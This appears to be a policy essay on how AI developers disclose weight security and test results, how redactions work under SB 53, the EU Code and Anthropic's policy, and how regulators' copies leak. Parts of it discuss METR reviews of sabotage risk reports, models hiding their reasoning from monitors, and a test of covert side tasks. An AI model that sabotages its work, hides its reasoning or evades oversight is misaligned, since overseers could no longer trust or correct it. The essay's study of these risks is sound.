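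Secrecy can slow an intruder down even when a defence does not depend on it. An intruder who has to explore a network to find the weights may set off an alarm on the way, whereas one with a diagram can go straight there. Developers are therefore right to keep diagrams to themselves, even if a sound design should stay secure when they leak. That principle is a good reason to distrust a company that will not describe its defences even in general terms, but it does little to justify demanding the diagrams.

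### One store of weights, described four ways

The invented example below describes the same store of weights at four levels of detail and marks the row where the text begins to help an intruder.

| Level | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Attestation | "I certify that we protect our model weights against theft by outsiders and employees." |
| Summary | "We aim to withstand criminal groups and dishonest employees. We encrypt the weights, restrict access to them and watch for attempts to copy them. Outside specialists test these protections every year." |
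| Checkable report | "Our goal is SL3. Twelve employees can work with the weights, and only through software that blocks direct copying. Two people from different teams must approve any export. A hardware limit means that copying our largest model over the network would take at least 90 days. Six outside specialists attacked the store for eight weeks, using our design documents, our source code and an ordinary employee's account. They did not obtain the weights. They found 14 weaknesses, three of them serious. We repaired two of the three within 21 days, and the specialists confirmed the repairs. We will repair the third by 30 June." |
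| *Help to an intruder begins here* | "The third serious weakness is in the way the backup system checks identities." |
| Raw records | "We enclose the network diagrams, the names of the twelve employees, the guards' timetable and the specialists' full report, including the steps they took." |

Most thieves would already assume everything in the summary. The checkable report contains much more detail but still does not reveal where to begin. An expert at a regulator, though, would have several good questions after reading it. The specialists started with an ordinary employee's account, so did anyone test what one of the twelve could do? Did the specialists try to enter the building? Why does the third repair take longer than the others?

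The sentence about the backup system reveals too much because a thief could use it to find the flaw before it is repaired. Names, room numbers, guard times and exact software versions could help a thief in the same way. After 30 June the sentence would be fairly harmless, provided that the repair worked and no other system had the same flaw.

It is not always clear whether a detail merely describes a defence or exposes it. A criminal who reads the number twelve learns that few people are worth bribing, and might find some of their names online. A cautious developer could write "fewer than twenty" without making the report much less useful. Officials also have to consider a report alongside what is already public, since two harmless facts can be revealing together.

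Raw records add less in security reports than in safety tests, where transcripts can show why a model failed. With a network diagram, the main question is whether the network matches the developer's description. An outside specialist can check this on site and report the answer, so the agency does not have to keep the diagram.

### Certificates, break-in tests and repair times

Regulators could also rely on substitutes for a detailed description. The most familiar is certification, in which an assessor compares a company's defences with a published standard. The regulator receives the assessor's verdict but no diagrams of the defences. RAND's measures for SL3 include existing standards, such as NIST SP 800-171, the US guide to protecting sensitive government information held by outside organisations, and the top level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification scheme. Thiergart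 and colleagues built on a different NIST standard, SP 800-53, partly because many high-security organisations already use it.

General standards leave gaps, however, so Thiergart and colleagues had to add requirements, such as the isolated areas for weights. A certificate can also cover only part of a company. If it covers the office network but not the machines that train the models, it doesn't show whether the weights are protected. A regulator should at least ask what the assessor examined, when, and which exceptions it allowed. The answers fit on one page and reveal very little about the defences.

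Rigid standards can also, as RAND warns, draw a company's attention away from its own security needs and towards a fixed list.

A summary of a penetration test, or staged break-in, gives more direct evidence. But it has the same weakness as a safety test that a model fails. Perhaps the defences are strong, or perhaps the testers were inexperienced, had only three days or were not allowed to touch the important systems. For SL3 RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the design and code, which also tests what an insider could do. It separately calls for tests of the physical premises. A useful summary would therefore state:

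- who the testers were, and how much time and money they had;
- what information and access they started with;
- which systems, buildings and methods were off limits;
- whether they reached the weights, and how many serious weaknesses they found;
- whether they came back to check the repairs.

Developers can state all of this without describing any method of attack. They should normally keep the list of exclusions out of public versions, since it might show which areas have not been examined.

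Counts of open weaknesses and repair times are cheaper to produce and show whether a company keeps up with its problems. They are also easy to misread. Imagine that testers find 20 serious weaknesses, of which the company repairs 19 after ten days each and leaves one open for 200 days. The average time for completed repairs is ten days, which sounds excellent. If one includes the open weakness at its current age, the average is

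(19 × 10 + 200) ÷ 20 = 19.5 days

Even this figure does not show the age of the oldest serious weakness still open. That number matters most to an official, and a developer can report it without revealing where the weakness is.

Counts can also reward the wrong behaviour. A company that tests thoroughly will usually find more weaknesses and look worse than one that barely tests. It can improve its figures by testing less or by calling a serious weakness moderate. Regulators should therefore consider the counts alongside the amount of testing, and preferably have the outside testers decide which weaknesses are serious. The figures are then good for spotting a company that is falling behind, but they cannot show that its defences would stop a capable thief.

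### A precedent from the stock market

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) has already had to decide how much companies should disclose about a security failure. The rule it adopted in 2023 makes listed companies publicly report cyber incidents that matter to investors. Its proposal would have required them to say whether an incident was ongoing, whether it had compromised data and whether they had repaired the damage. Opponents said these details would give attackers a road map and might make targets of other companies with the same flaw.

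The SEC dropped those three requirements and focused on the incident's effect on the company. It also added an instruction that companies "need not disclose specific or technical information" about their planned response, their cybersecurity systems, related networks and devices, or potential vulnerabilities. The exemption covers only detail that "would impede the registrant's response or remediation of the incident". It does not excuse a company from disclosing the incident or giving a general description.

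Some commenters wanted the SEC to let companies stay silent until an incident was over, to avoid alerting the intruders. The SEC refused, partly because of evidence that late disclosure leaves shares mispriced and lets people who know about the incident profit from it. A company can delay its report only if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

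A rule for AI developers could borrow the wording of the SEC's exemption. The exemption depends on the effect of disclosing a particular detail, which makes it more precise than one for "sensitive information", and a company could no longer use it to withhold most details once it had repaired the flaw. But the SEC's rule covers incidents that have already happened, and its reports are for investors, who mainly need to know what an incident will cost. An AI regulator also has to judge defences that nobody has yet broken, and the exemption doesn't specify how much detail that requires.

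Public reports can be short if fuller information goes elsewhere. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* quotes Gerding, an SEC official, as saying that the commission's cybersecurity disclosure rule does not prevent companies from sharing more privately than they put in the public filing.

Critics think the rule still reveals too much. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* argues that announcing an incident before the company has contained it can alert attackers to unrepaired flaws. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities associations, asks for the repeal of the incident rule and a related duty to describe cybersecurity processes every year. The associations say that even naming the role of the officer in charge helps criminals,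 who can impersonate that person in a fraudulent email. Neither request seems to have led to a formal proposal so far.

The letter also says that companies' annual descriptions have become so similar that investors learn little from them. This weakens the claim that the descriptions are dangerous, because an attacker would also learn little about any one company from near-identical text. SIFMA replies that shared practices could expose many companies at once. That is possible, but a capable attacker would have little need for the filings to learn that banks have committees and response plans.

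The associations make a better point when they say that operational detail belongs in the confidential reports that banks already have to file with regulators. Frontier AI developers give the EU's AI Office a private description of their defences, but SB 53 doesn't require them to give California a comparable report. For AI, the associations' argument therefore supports creating a confidential report in the United States before cutting the public one.

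### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

Bommasani and colleagues found that the public could learn little about developers' security in 2025. The EU's Code, published that July, seemed unlikely to change this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out at the time that developers have to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than others on the European market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce that risk.

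Since 2026, California's law has required larger developers to publish at least a general description of how they protect unreleased weights. Some of the most concrete information about developers' security came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of intrusions by their models.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues may well be the year's most detailed public text on protecting weights. Outsiders know much more than they did in 2025 about what excellent security would look like, but they still cannot tell how much of it any particular company has built.

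A company could show officials that it meets a basic security requirement, without helping a thief, by including one sentence in its report: "We store weights only on servers." According to *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, although the speaker expects this to become rarer. RAND would have them keep weights only on servers from SL2 onwards, well below the level needed to stop a criminal syndicate. A company that could not truthfully write the sentence would have a good reason to move its weights before the report was due.

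## Withholding details that would help attackers or rivals

A developer can leave its security guards' schedule out of a report without weakening its argument that a model is secure. Some details that would help an attacker or a rival are harder to omit because they are also evidence for the report's conclusion. Developers usually respond with redaction, which means removing passages before certain readers receive the report. California and the EU both allow this, but they differ on who receives the full text and whether other readers must be told that something was removed.

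### What a test report can give away

Some details would help someone do harm, such as prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, biological or chemical procedures that a model wrote during a test, and software flaws that nobody has fixed. During a hacking test, a model might find a flaw in another developer's software that thousands of organisations use, and a report that described it before a fix was available would put all of them at risk.

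Other content is commercially sensitive because a rival could learn from it how a developer trains its models, how much computing power it uses, what unreleased models it has and when it plans to launch them.

| Content | What a regulator needs to know | When the danger passes |
|---|---|---|
| Working prompts | How many tries the testers needed, and whether the developer has blocked the method | When the method no longer works on any widely available model |
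| Biological procedures | How experts rated the model's answers | Perhaps never |
| Unrepaired software flaws | How many the model found, how serious they were and how much help it had | When most users have installed the repair |
| Training methods | Whether training could have taught the model to hide its reasoning | When rivals have found the method or a better one |
| Computing use | How much more went into this model than into the last one | Probably after a few generations of models |
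| Unreleased models and launch plans | Whether the company already uses a more capable model internally | At the launch |

Officials usually need only facts about hazardous content, not the content itself. For example, they can judge most biology tests from the test method and the experts' ratings, without seeing the hazardous procedure. Commercial content is more difficult because an evaluator may need the same fact that a rival wants.

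### When a trade secret is also evidence

Training methods and computing use are often trade secrets, which roughly means that their secrecy makes them valuable and the company takes care to protect it. They can also be central to an argument about safety. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text and the proposed redactions, and asked it to comment publicly on both.

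Part of the argument was that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. One way to support this is to estimate the growth in "effective compute", which takes account of better algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which a developer uses three times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient:

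3 × 3 = 9

If a developer's effective compute has grown ninefold from an old model to a new one, a rival who learned this figure could work out how much the developer's algorithms had improved. The rival would need to estimate the growth in computation from the developer's chip purchases, then divide nine by that estimate. But an evaluator needs the same figure to judge whether experience with the old model is a good guide to the new one.

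Training methods raise the same problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of dangerous intentions. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent, the reasoning becomes weaker evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Neither a reader with only the first version nor a reviewer with no right to ask about training could have discovered this.

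The EU's Code of Practice treats the readability of a model's written reasoning as relevant to a regulator. Samwald and colleagues' examples of information for a Model Report include changes that make this reasoning harder for people to follow.

### Who decides what to cut, and who sees the rest

Under California and EU rules and Anthropic's own policy, the developer makes the initial decision about what to withhold from the public, but they differ on almost everything that happens after that.

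| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for cuts in the public version | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with federal or state law | Keeping safeguards and security effective, protecting sensitive commercial information | Legal or contractual duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and other reasons |
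| Must the public version mark and explain each cut? | It must describe the cut and the reason, as far as the need for secrecy allows | No | It must disclose each cut and should aim to give a brief reason |
| Who receives the full text? | The rule on cuts names nobody | The AI Office | At least 200 employees and, in some cases, an outside reviewer |
| How long must the developer keep it? | Five years | At least ten years after the model's launch for supporting documents | The rules on cuts give no period |

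Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a safety framework or a transparency report may redact only what is "necessary" to protect one of the interests the law lists. The law does not require anyone to approve redactions beforehand. The published document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", but only as far as the concerns behind it permit. A developer might therefore write "we have removed a passage to protect our cybersecurity" without giving further detail.

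The five-year retention rule means the full text should still exist if someone later questions a redaction, but it does not entitle any official to read that text. The attorney general could probably seek it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation, and that reason might be in the redacted passage.

SB 53 also requires an explanation only when a developer removes something from a document. A developer that publishes ten pages about a test with three cuts must explain all three, but it would owe no explanation if it published one vague sentence instead. Since the law requires only summaries, a cautious lawyer may well advise the company to publish only the vague sentence.

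The EU Code gives officials much more information. The AI Office receives a developer's unredacted safety framework within five business days of the company's final approval, and the same deadline applies to updates. It also receives the whole Model Report, subject to the exception for national security law. That exception covers any such laws "to which Signatories are subject", so an American developer might have to withhold something from the AI Office because of US law.

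Developers cannot cut material from the AI Office's copy of the Model Report on grounds of commercial sensitivity or public safety. As a result, the random samples that the Code requires from each relevant test could include dangerous answers about biology, which the AI Office would need to store very securely.

Developers can leave more out of other documents they send to the AI Office. A developer may remove details from an incident report to comply with other EU laws. It must share reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so its contract with a reviewer could keep part of a critical report from the AI Office. But the AI Office can ask for a much more detailed description of a model's architecture than the high-level one in the Model Report.

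The European public gets much less. A developer that has to publish a summary may remove sensitive material, and the Code does not require it to mark or explain the removals. Californian readers should therefore know more than European readers about what is missing, even though the European regulator knows far more than its Californian counterpart.

### What METR found when it saw the full text

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a redaction was justified without reading the removed text. Anthropic's risk reports are a useful example because METR saw material withheld from the public and published its opinion.

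For the 2025 report, METR considered what the cuts covered, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the report. Anthropic has since added these criteria to its policy.

Anthropic had removed fairly small passages about the filtering of training data, training methods, differences between successive models, and the progress of its internal research. It said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the passages fell into these categories and that the details would plausibly benefit competitors. It thought publishing them would do little for transparency or safety, or would even do harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could be confident that nothing was missing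 elsewhere.

Anthropic's estimate of effective compute was one of the few redactions that mattered to METR's assessment of the claims. METR accepted that the figures should stay secret but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information. The public report then disclosed that METR had received the estimate and gave some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed. This was a good compromise, but METR could not directly verify the estimate, so it had to trust Anthropic, and readers had to trust METR.

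Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five passages cut, each with a footnote, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic attributed four of the cuts to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside. METR also found two of the labels imprecise. One passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive, and the passage cut for public safety also concerned the company's operational security.

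Imprecise labels for redactions could matter more when a law limits what developers can redact. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets but does not mention other commercially sensitive information. If a passage is commercially sensitive but not a trade secret, a developer needs one of the law's other grounds to remove it.

The cuts had little influence on METR's conclusions. Some of what METR learned in private correspondence mattered more, but it had never been in the report. For example, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed faults.

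Anthropic also told METR that an automated search of its training environments, meant to find any that might encourage a model to seek power, had failed to run on 4 percent of them. METR had considered the public account of this search a significant weakness, but changed its mind after Anthropic described the results and a basic human check of the environments that the search had missed. METR judged only the marked cuts and did not consider whether Anthropic should have put its private answers in the report.

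### The report with nothing to uncover

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows more clearly why a reviewer should look beyond the marked cuts. The report argued, among other things, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. The main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

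METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a section with no cuts that Anthropic wanted METR to assess. But Anthropic also gave METR the questions from its employee survey and summaries of its follow-up conversations, which revealed two problems. Five employees had at first given answers that implied a higher chance that the model met the threshold, and when Anthropic contacted them to clarify, one never directly answered the question. The claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold was therefore inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption.

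The other problem was that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 45 percent would have given the same answer, although a 45 percent chance would be alarming. METR considered the report's evidence inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because it had other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use.

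The original report had no black bar or footnote to warn readers of either problem. The published result was a summary that left out details, including the answer options. A rule that covers only redactions would not have helped, but a rule that requires checkable reports would have made Anthropic state the question and the possible answers.

METR's three reviews show that outside review can work, but they are limited evidence about the industry. They cover one reviewer and one developer, which asked for the reviews. A company that knows an outsider will judge its cuts has good reason to make them carefully. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and in the 2026 reviews Anthropic could veto publication. In the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5.

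### Is secrecy overused?

Developers have a credible case that publishing some details would help their competitors. METR, which generally favours disclosure, accepted that case for the 2025 cuts and for four of the five in 2026. A single number, such as effective compute, can reveal a company's progress in algorithms. RAND has warned that valuable know-how can leak in a short conversation, so a rival could presumably learn a good deal from a page about training. METR judged the harm plausible but did not try to measure it, which would be hard to do reliably because competitors do not disclose what they copy.

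Developers also appear to keep more secret than they need to. Reed and colleagues compared model reports and found that some developers published information that others left out. Another, smaller example is METR's view that part of a redacted passage could have been public.

The employee survey is a better example. Anthropic checked METR's review for sensitive information before publication and removed nothing, so METR could publish the survey's title, its most important question and the lowest possible answer, "unlikely". Anthropic could evidently have published these details too, and knowing the lowest answer would not have helped a rival much.

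Companies may also prefer to withhold results that embarrass them. METR did not report any cuts made to hide bad news, but the public reports omitted some unflattering details, including the problems with the experiments on Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have thought these details too minor to include, but outsiders cannot judge whether they were if they don't know the details exist.

Both sides are partly right, because they tend to have different details in mind. The case for secrecy is strongest for hazardous content and good for training methods and computing use. It is weak for the number of attempts, the wording of a question or how a test was scored, the details a regulator most often needs to interpret a result.

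Competitive harm is a weaker reason to withhold information from readers who can keep it confidential, as Anthropic accepts in its policy. Under the policy, outside reviewers see everything except what the company must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The company says it would not withhold information from them merely because it is sensitive or might leak. A developer that lets a nonprofit read its training details under a contract will find it harder to argue that a government agency should never see them, provided the agency can protect them equally well.

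### Reasons, reviewers, delays and separate versions

Requiring a reason for every cut is the cheapest remedy. "Intellectual property" tells a reader very little, since it could describe a training method, a customer's name or the title of a survey. An invented example shows how much more a developer could write without revealing the secret:

"We have removed one figure, the growth in effective compute between two models, because rivals could use it to work out our progress in algorithms. Our claim that the new model is not dramatically more capable depends on this figure, which an outside reviewer has seen."

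The first sentence describes the nature of the cut and the reason for it, as SB 53 requires. The second is at least as useful, because it shows an official where the argument rests on evidence that the public cannot check. Regulators could ask for such a sentence whenever a cut affects a conclusion. Occasionally, even giving the reason would reveal too much, such as the existence of an unrepaired flaw. The developer should then explain the cut only to the regulator.

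A stated reason for withholding details can still be wrong, so someone independent needs to read the full text. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if two conditions hold. The first is that a covered model is "highly capable", for example, able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the report is "significantly redacted", so that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy, calls the first condition a very high bar. Senior people in or close to the company judge whether the second is met, although the many employees who can read the full report may object.

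In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the company's board, the power to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This fills part of the gap, but a regulator could close it more simply by letting only the content of the redactions determine whether review is required. If a redacted passage supports an important safety claim, someone outside the company should read it, regardless of the model's capabilities.

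The reviewer also needs time and the right to ask questions. The 2025 review took nearly ten weeks from first draft to finished document. In 2026 METR needed three weeks for the sabotage report and more than seven for the section on automated research, even though Opus 4.6 was already in public use. A review before release would have to be quicker or start earlier. The reviewer would also lack the evidence of weeks without a major incident, which made METR more confident about Opus 4.6.

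Many secrets lose their value over time, so a developer could also publish some withheld passages later. By early 2026 Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a rival would have learned less from the growth in effective compute between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, though that figure might still have revealed something about the company's rate of progress. Delayed publication does not suit dangerous biological procedures, which may remain dangerous indefinitely. Publishing prompts later also requires care, because a method that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's.

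SB 53 does not require developers to publish redacted passages once the reason for secrecy no longer applies. Lawmakers could require developers to set a date for reconsidering each redaction. Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so it could review its earlier redactions two to four times a year without creating a new procedure. Late publication would let researchers check whether the developer's judgement had been sound, though it would not help officials decide whether a model was safe when it was released.

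The EU already uses separate public and confidential versions of reports, which give officials the evidence they need sooner. But the confidential version puts all the sensitive material in one more place from which it could leak. A developer may also feel free to make the public version less detailed because the regulator has the full one.

A developer can make the public version from the regulator's copy by replacing each sensitive passage with a marked gap and a reason. Readers can then see where material was removed, and officials can compare the two versions line by line. With a fresh summary, readers cannot tell which parts of the argument were left out.

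## How reports leak and how they can be protected

A regulator that receives the full text of a report has to keep that text secret for as long as it holds a copy. Government agencies have already lost, or come close to losing, files much like those AI regulators now collect. Two well-documented cases involve security plans for American chemical plants and confidential information about banks.

### From draft to archive

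Suppose a developer writes a report on a new model's tests and the defences around its weights. Engineers and lawyers exchange drafts, and many colleagues may read the final text. The developer then emails the report to the regulator or uploads it to a government portal. Copies of an emailed report stay in the sender's and recipient's mailboxes until someone deletes them.

The number of copies grows once a report is inside government. An official might save it to a shared folder and forward it to another agency that knows more about pathogens. Contractors who run government computers may also be able to open it. Officials who change jobs can take files with them or keep a password that nobody cancels. Someone preparing a public version might draw black bars over the sensitive lines without noticing that readers can still copy the text underneath. An archived copy may remain for years after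 anyone needs it.

### Chemical plants' security plans

Chemical plants in the United States used the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, to report which dangerous substances they held and how they guarded them. An intruder attacked the system from 23 to 26 January 2024.

According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, a plant's files could include its address, the amount of each chemical, the location of its security features, and the kinds of fence, lock, alarm and computer protection it used. Plants also submitted the names and birth dates, and sometimes the passport numbers, of people who needed access to restricted areas, so the government could check them for links to terrorism. An AI developer's network diagrams and access lists would be similarly useful to a thief.

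The intruder installed a program for running commands remotely on a device that managed outside connections, and used the program several times over two days. CISA took the system offline and found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted all the files and hidden the keys from anyone with the intruder's kind of access, but it still treated the files as possibly exposed.

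CISA (2024) wrote to the plants on 20 June, nearly five months after the intrusion. If someone had copied a plant's security plan, the plant's managers could have spent those months without knowing that they should change their security measures.

### Bank supervisors' email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises about a thousand banks and similar institutions, and its examiners routinely receive confidential information from them. In a letter to chief executives, the OCC (2025) said that an intruder had used an account with administrator privileges to read officials' emails and attachments. The agency learned of the intrusion from Microsoft, which noticed unusual activity and warned it on 11 February 2025.

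An intruder probably had access to about 148,000 OCC emails, starting in roughly May 2023, according to SIFMA (2025), a letter to the Treasury from four financial trade associations. That access had probably lasted more than a year when SIIA objected to email as a channel for AI reports in 2024. A mailbox can be more useful to an attacker than the reports in it, because it may also show which of a company's answers the examiners doubted.

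In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC said there was no indication of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it announced that the emails included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of the institutions it regulates. It had to review all the compromised messages to find out which institutions were affected. It used a contractor for part of this review, which was probably unavoidable but gave another organisation access to the same material. A contractor had also managed the email system, and the OCC said it had since tightened its oversight.

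The associations listed other failures at financial regulators, including an intrusion at the Treasury in December 2024. After a 2023 breach at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an inspector general found that the bureau did not properly limit access to confidential supervisory files and had no defined procedure for telling affected firms about a breach.

### Did banks share less afterwards?

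JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic sharing with the OCC, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Banking Dive, also citing unnamed sources, reported that Bank of America had done the same. Citi had not changed its practice, reportedly because it already did not send classified information by email. In June 2025, two months after the OCC's announcement, SIFMA wrote that firms had disconnected from the agency and were still working to reconnect.

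The OCC had provided independent attestations for some of its systems. The associations replied that it should not make banks reconnect until the banks' own security requirements had been met. The banks evidently wanted more than an attestation from their regulator, as regulators often do from the companies they supervise.

These pauses mainly affected how banks sent information. The OCC said its examiners still had the access they needed, according to MPA's *Major banks restrict data sharing after OCC cyber breach*. Nobody seems to have measured whether banks also wrote less, or less frankly, and outsiders would find it hard to do so because the files are confidential.

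Some institutions choose not to share security information, which includes network diagrams and lists of weaknesses, according to SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026). The paper, which sets out the safeguards that a coalition of trade associations prefers, does not say whether the breach prompted this. The associations want firms to keep their most sensitive security files, including penetration test results, entirely to themselves.

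The three main US bank regulators accepted part of this in a joint policy published in July 2026, the *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, 2026). Banks can now point out material they consider highly sensitive, and examiners will consider reading it at the bank or accepting a redacted version or a summary. Examiners can still take the full document if they need it for their records and their superiors approve. In its announcement, the Federal Reserve (2026) stressed that the agencies have access to such information at all times during an examination.

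A frontier AI developer that lost trust in a regulator could quietly write vaguer summaries where the law allows them, as SB 53 does. This would be harder under the EU's Code, which is more specific. How much a breach reduces candour therefore depends partly on how clearly the rule states what a report must contain.

### Attacks on the European Commission

The AI Office, which receives developers' unredacted Model Reports, is part of the European Commission. On 24 March 2026 an attacker breached the Commission's Amazon cloud account, months after an earlier incident that may have exposed staff details, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). A spokesman said the Commission's internal systems were not affected. CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, heard about the attack the next day, and the Commission told the public on 27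 March, much faster than CISA or the OCC.

On 28 March a criminal group published 350 gigabytes of stolen data, according to Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says*. It supposedly included confidential documents and contracts, though this description may come from the thieves. CERT-EU confirmed that the attacker had taken tens of thousands of files with one compromised credential. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of a shared hosting service, including at least 29 EU bodies outside the Commission.

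The Commission detected another attack in October, this time by intruders who used AI. Systems for staff payslips and medical claims went offline during a disruption of about ten days, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU Commission faces major data breach fears after cyberattack*. The extent of the loss was still unknown in mid-November, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (2026). Five days later, Kovacs's *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (2026) reported that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people who used EU Academy, a training platform.

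None of these accounts mentions reports from AI developers. The security of a public web platform or a training site is also a poor guide to how well the AI Office protects confidential files. But attackers are clearly interested in the Commission, and one stolen credential gave them data from dozens of organisations.

### AI test reports and the developers' own copies

No leak of an AI test report from a government seems to be publicly known yet. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reporting duties are new and the OCC's intruder went unnoticed for about 21 months. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing its reports on leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If officials keep writing these reports, the US government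 may build up a larger confidential archive.

That September, the government lawfully released 132 pages about its evaluation framework after a records request and a lawsuit, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

Developers have lost secrets of their own. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum.

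A rival who wants training methods would probably do better to approach a developer's employees than to attack a regulator, which has only a description of those methods. Someone who wants to compare several companies' defences has more reason to attack the regulator, because it may hold a report from every major developer, each written so that an official can quickly find the weak points. A report can also bring together facts that the developer had kept apart, such as the unrepaired flaws in different systems, and the developer's own copy then becomes a new target.

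### How copies and years add up

A simple model shows how the risk grows with the number of holders and the time they keep a report. Suppose that each of k organisations holds a copy, and that each has the same chance p of leaking it in any year. An organisation gets through one year without a leak with probability 1 − p. For there to be no leak at all, every organisation has to do this every year for t years, which makes k × t successes in a row. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

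1 − (1 − p)^(kt)

With a yearly chance of 2 percent, the results are as follows.

| Organisations with a copy | Years they keep it | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% |
| 5 | 10 | 64% |

Five organisations that each keep a report for one year create the same risk of a leak as one organisation that keeps it for five years. An agency that has to share a report widely can offset the added risk by setting an early deletion date.

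The 2 percent figure is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real yearly chance of theft, partly because many thefts go unnoticed, and the overall risk depends heavily on it. If each of five organisations has a 0.5 percent chance per year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is about 12 percent. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, it is about 72 percent. The yearly chance also varies between organisations and may rise as attackers use AI more.

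The formula assumes that leaks happen independently, which they often do not. Five agencies may store their copies with the same cloud company or hire the same contractor. If all five copies could leak only together, the chance of a leak over five years would be 10 percent instead of 40. But one intrusion could then expose every report those agencies hold, much as the March attack on the Commission affected dozens of clients at once. One leak can also cause another, for example when a stolen mailbox contains the password to a second agency's portal.

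The same arithmetic puts the regulator's copy in proportion. Suppose that the developer itself has a 5 percent chance of leaking the report each year. Over five years, the chance of a leak is 23 percent before any official sees the report. With one regulator at 2 percent a year, it becomes

1 − 0.95^5 × 0.98^5 ≈ 0.30

or 30 percent. In this example most of the risk comes from the developer, but the regulator still adds about seven percentage points. A regulator that asks for detail it will never read adds that risk for nothing.

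### Holding less

Collecting less is the most reliable protection, because an agency cannot leak a file it never received. SIFMA recommends samples or excerpts where a regulator is unlikely to analyse a complete set of records. For AI tests, however, a small sample can miss rare behaviour, as the EU's five samples may, and a developer that picks the sample can leave out the worst cases.

SIFMA also suggests sending screenshots instead of editable files, since thieves find it harder to extract data from screenshots. Officials would too, and an expert who wanted to recalculate a score would have to type in the numbers by hand.

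Sometimes an agency needs information after a breach that it never collected. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people that chemical plants submitted for terrorism checks. After the intrusion, it could not warn those people directly, so it asked the plants to pass on the message or voluntarily supply the addresses. An AI regulator should at least keep an up-to-date emergency contact for every developer, since this takes little effort and reveals almost nothing sensitive.

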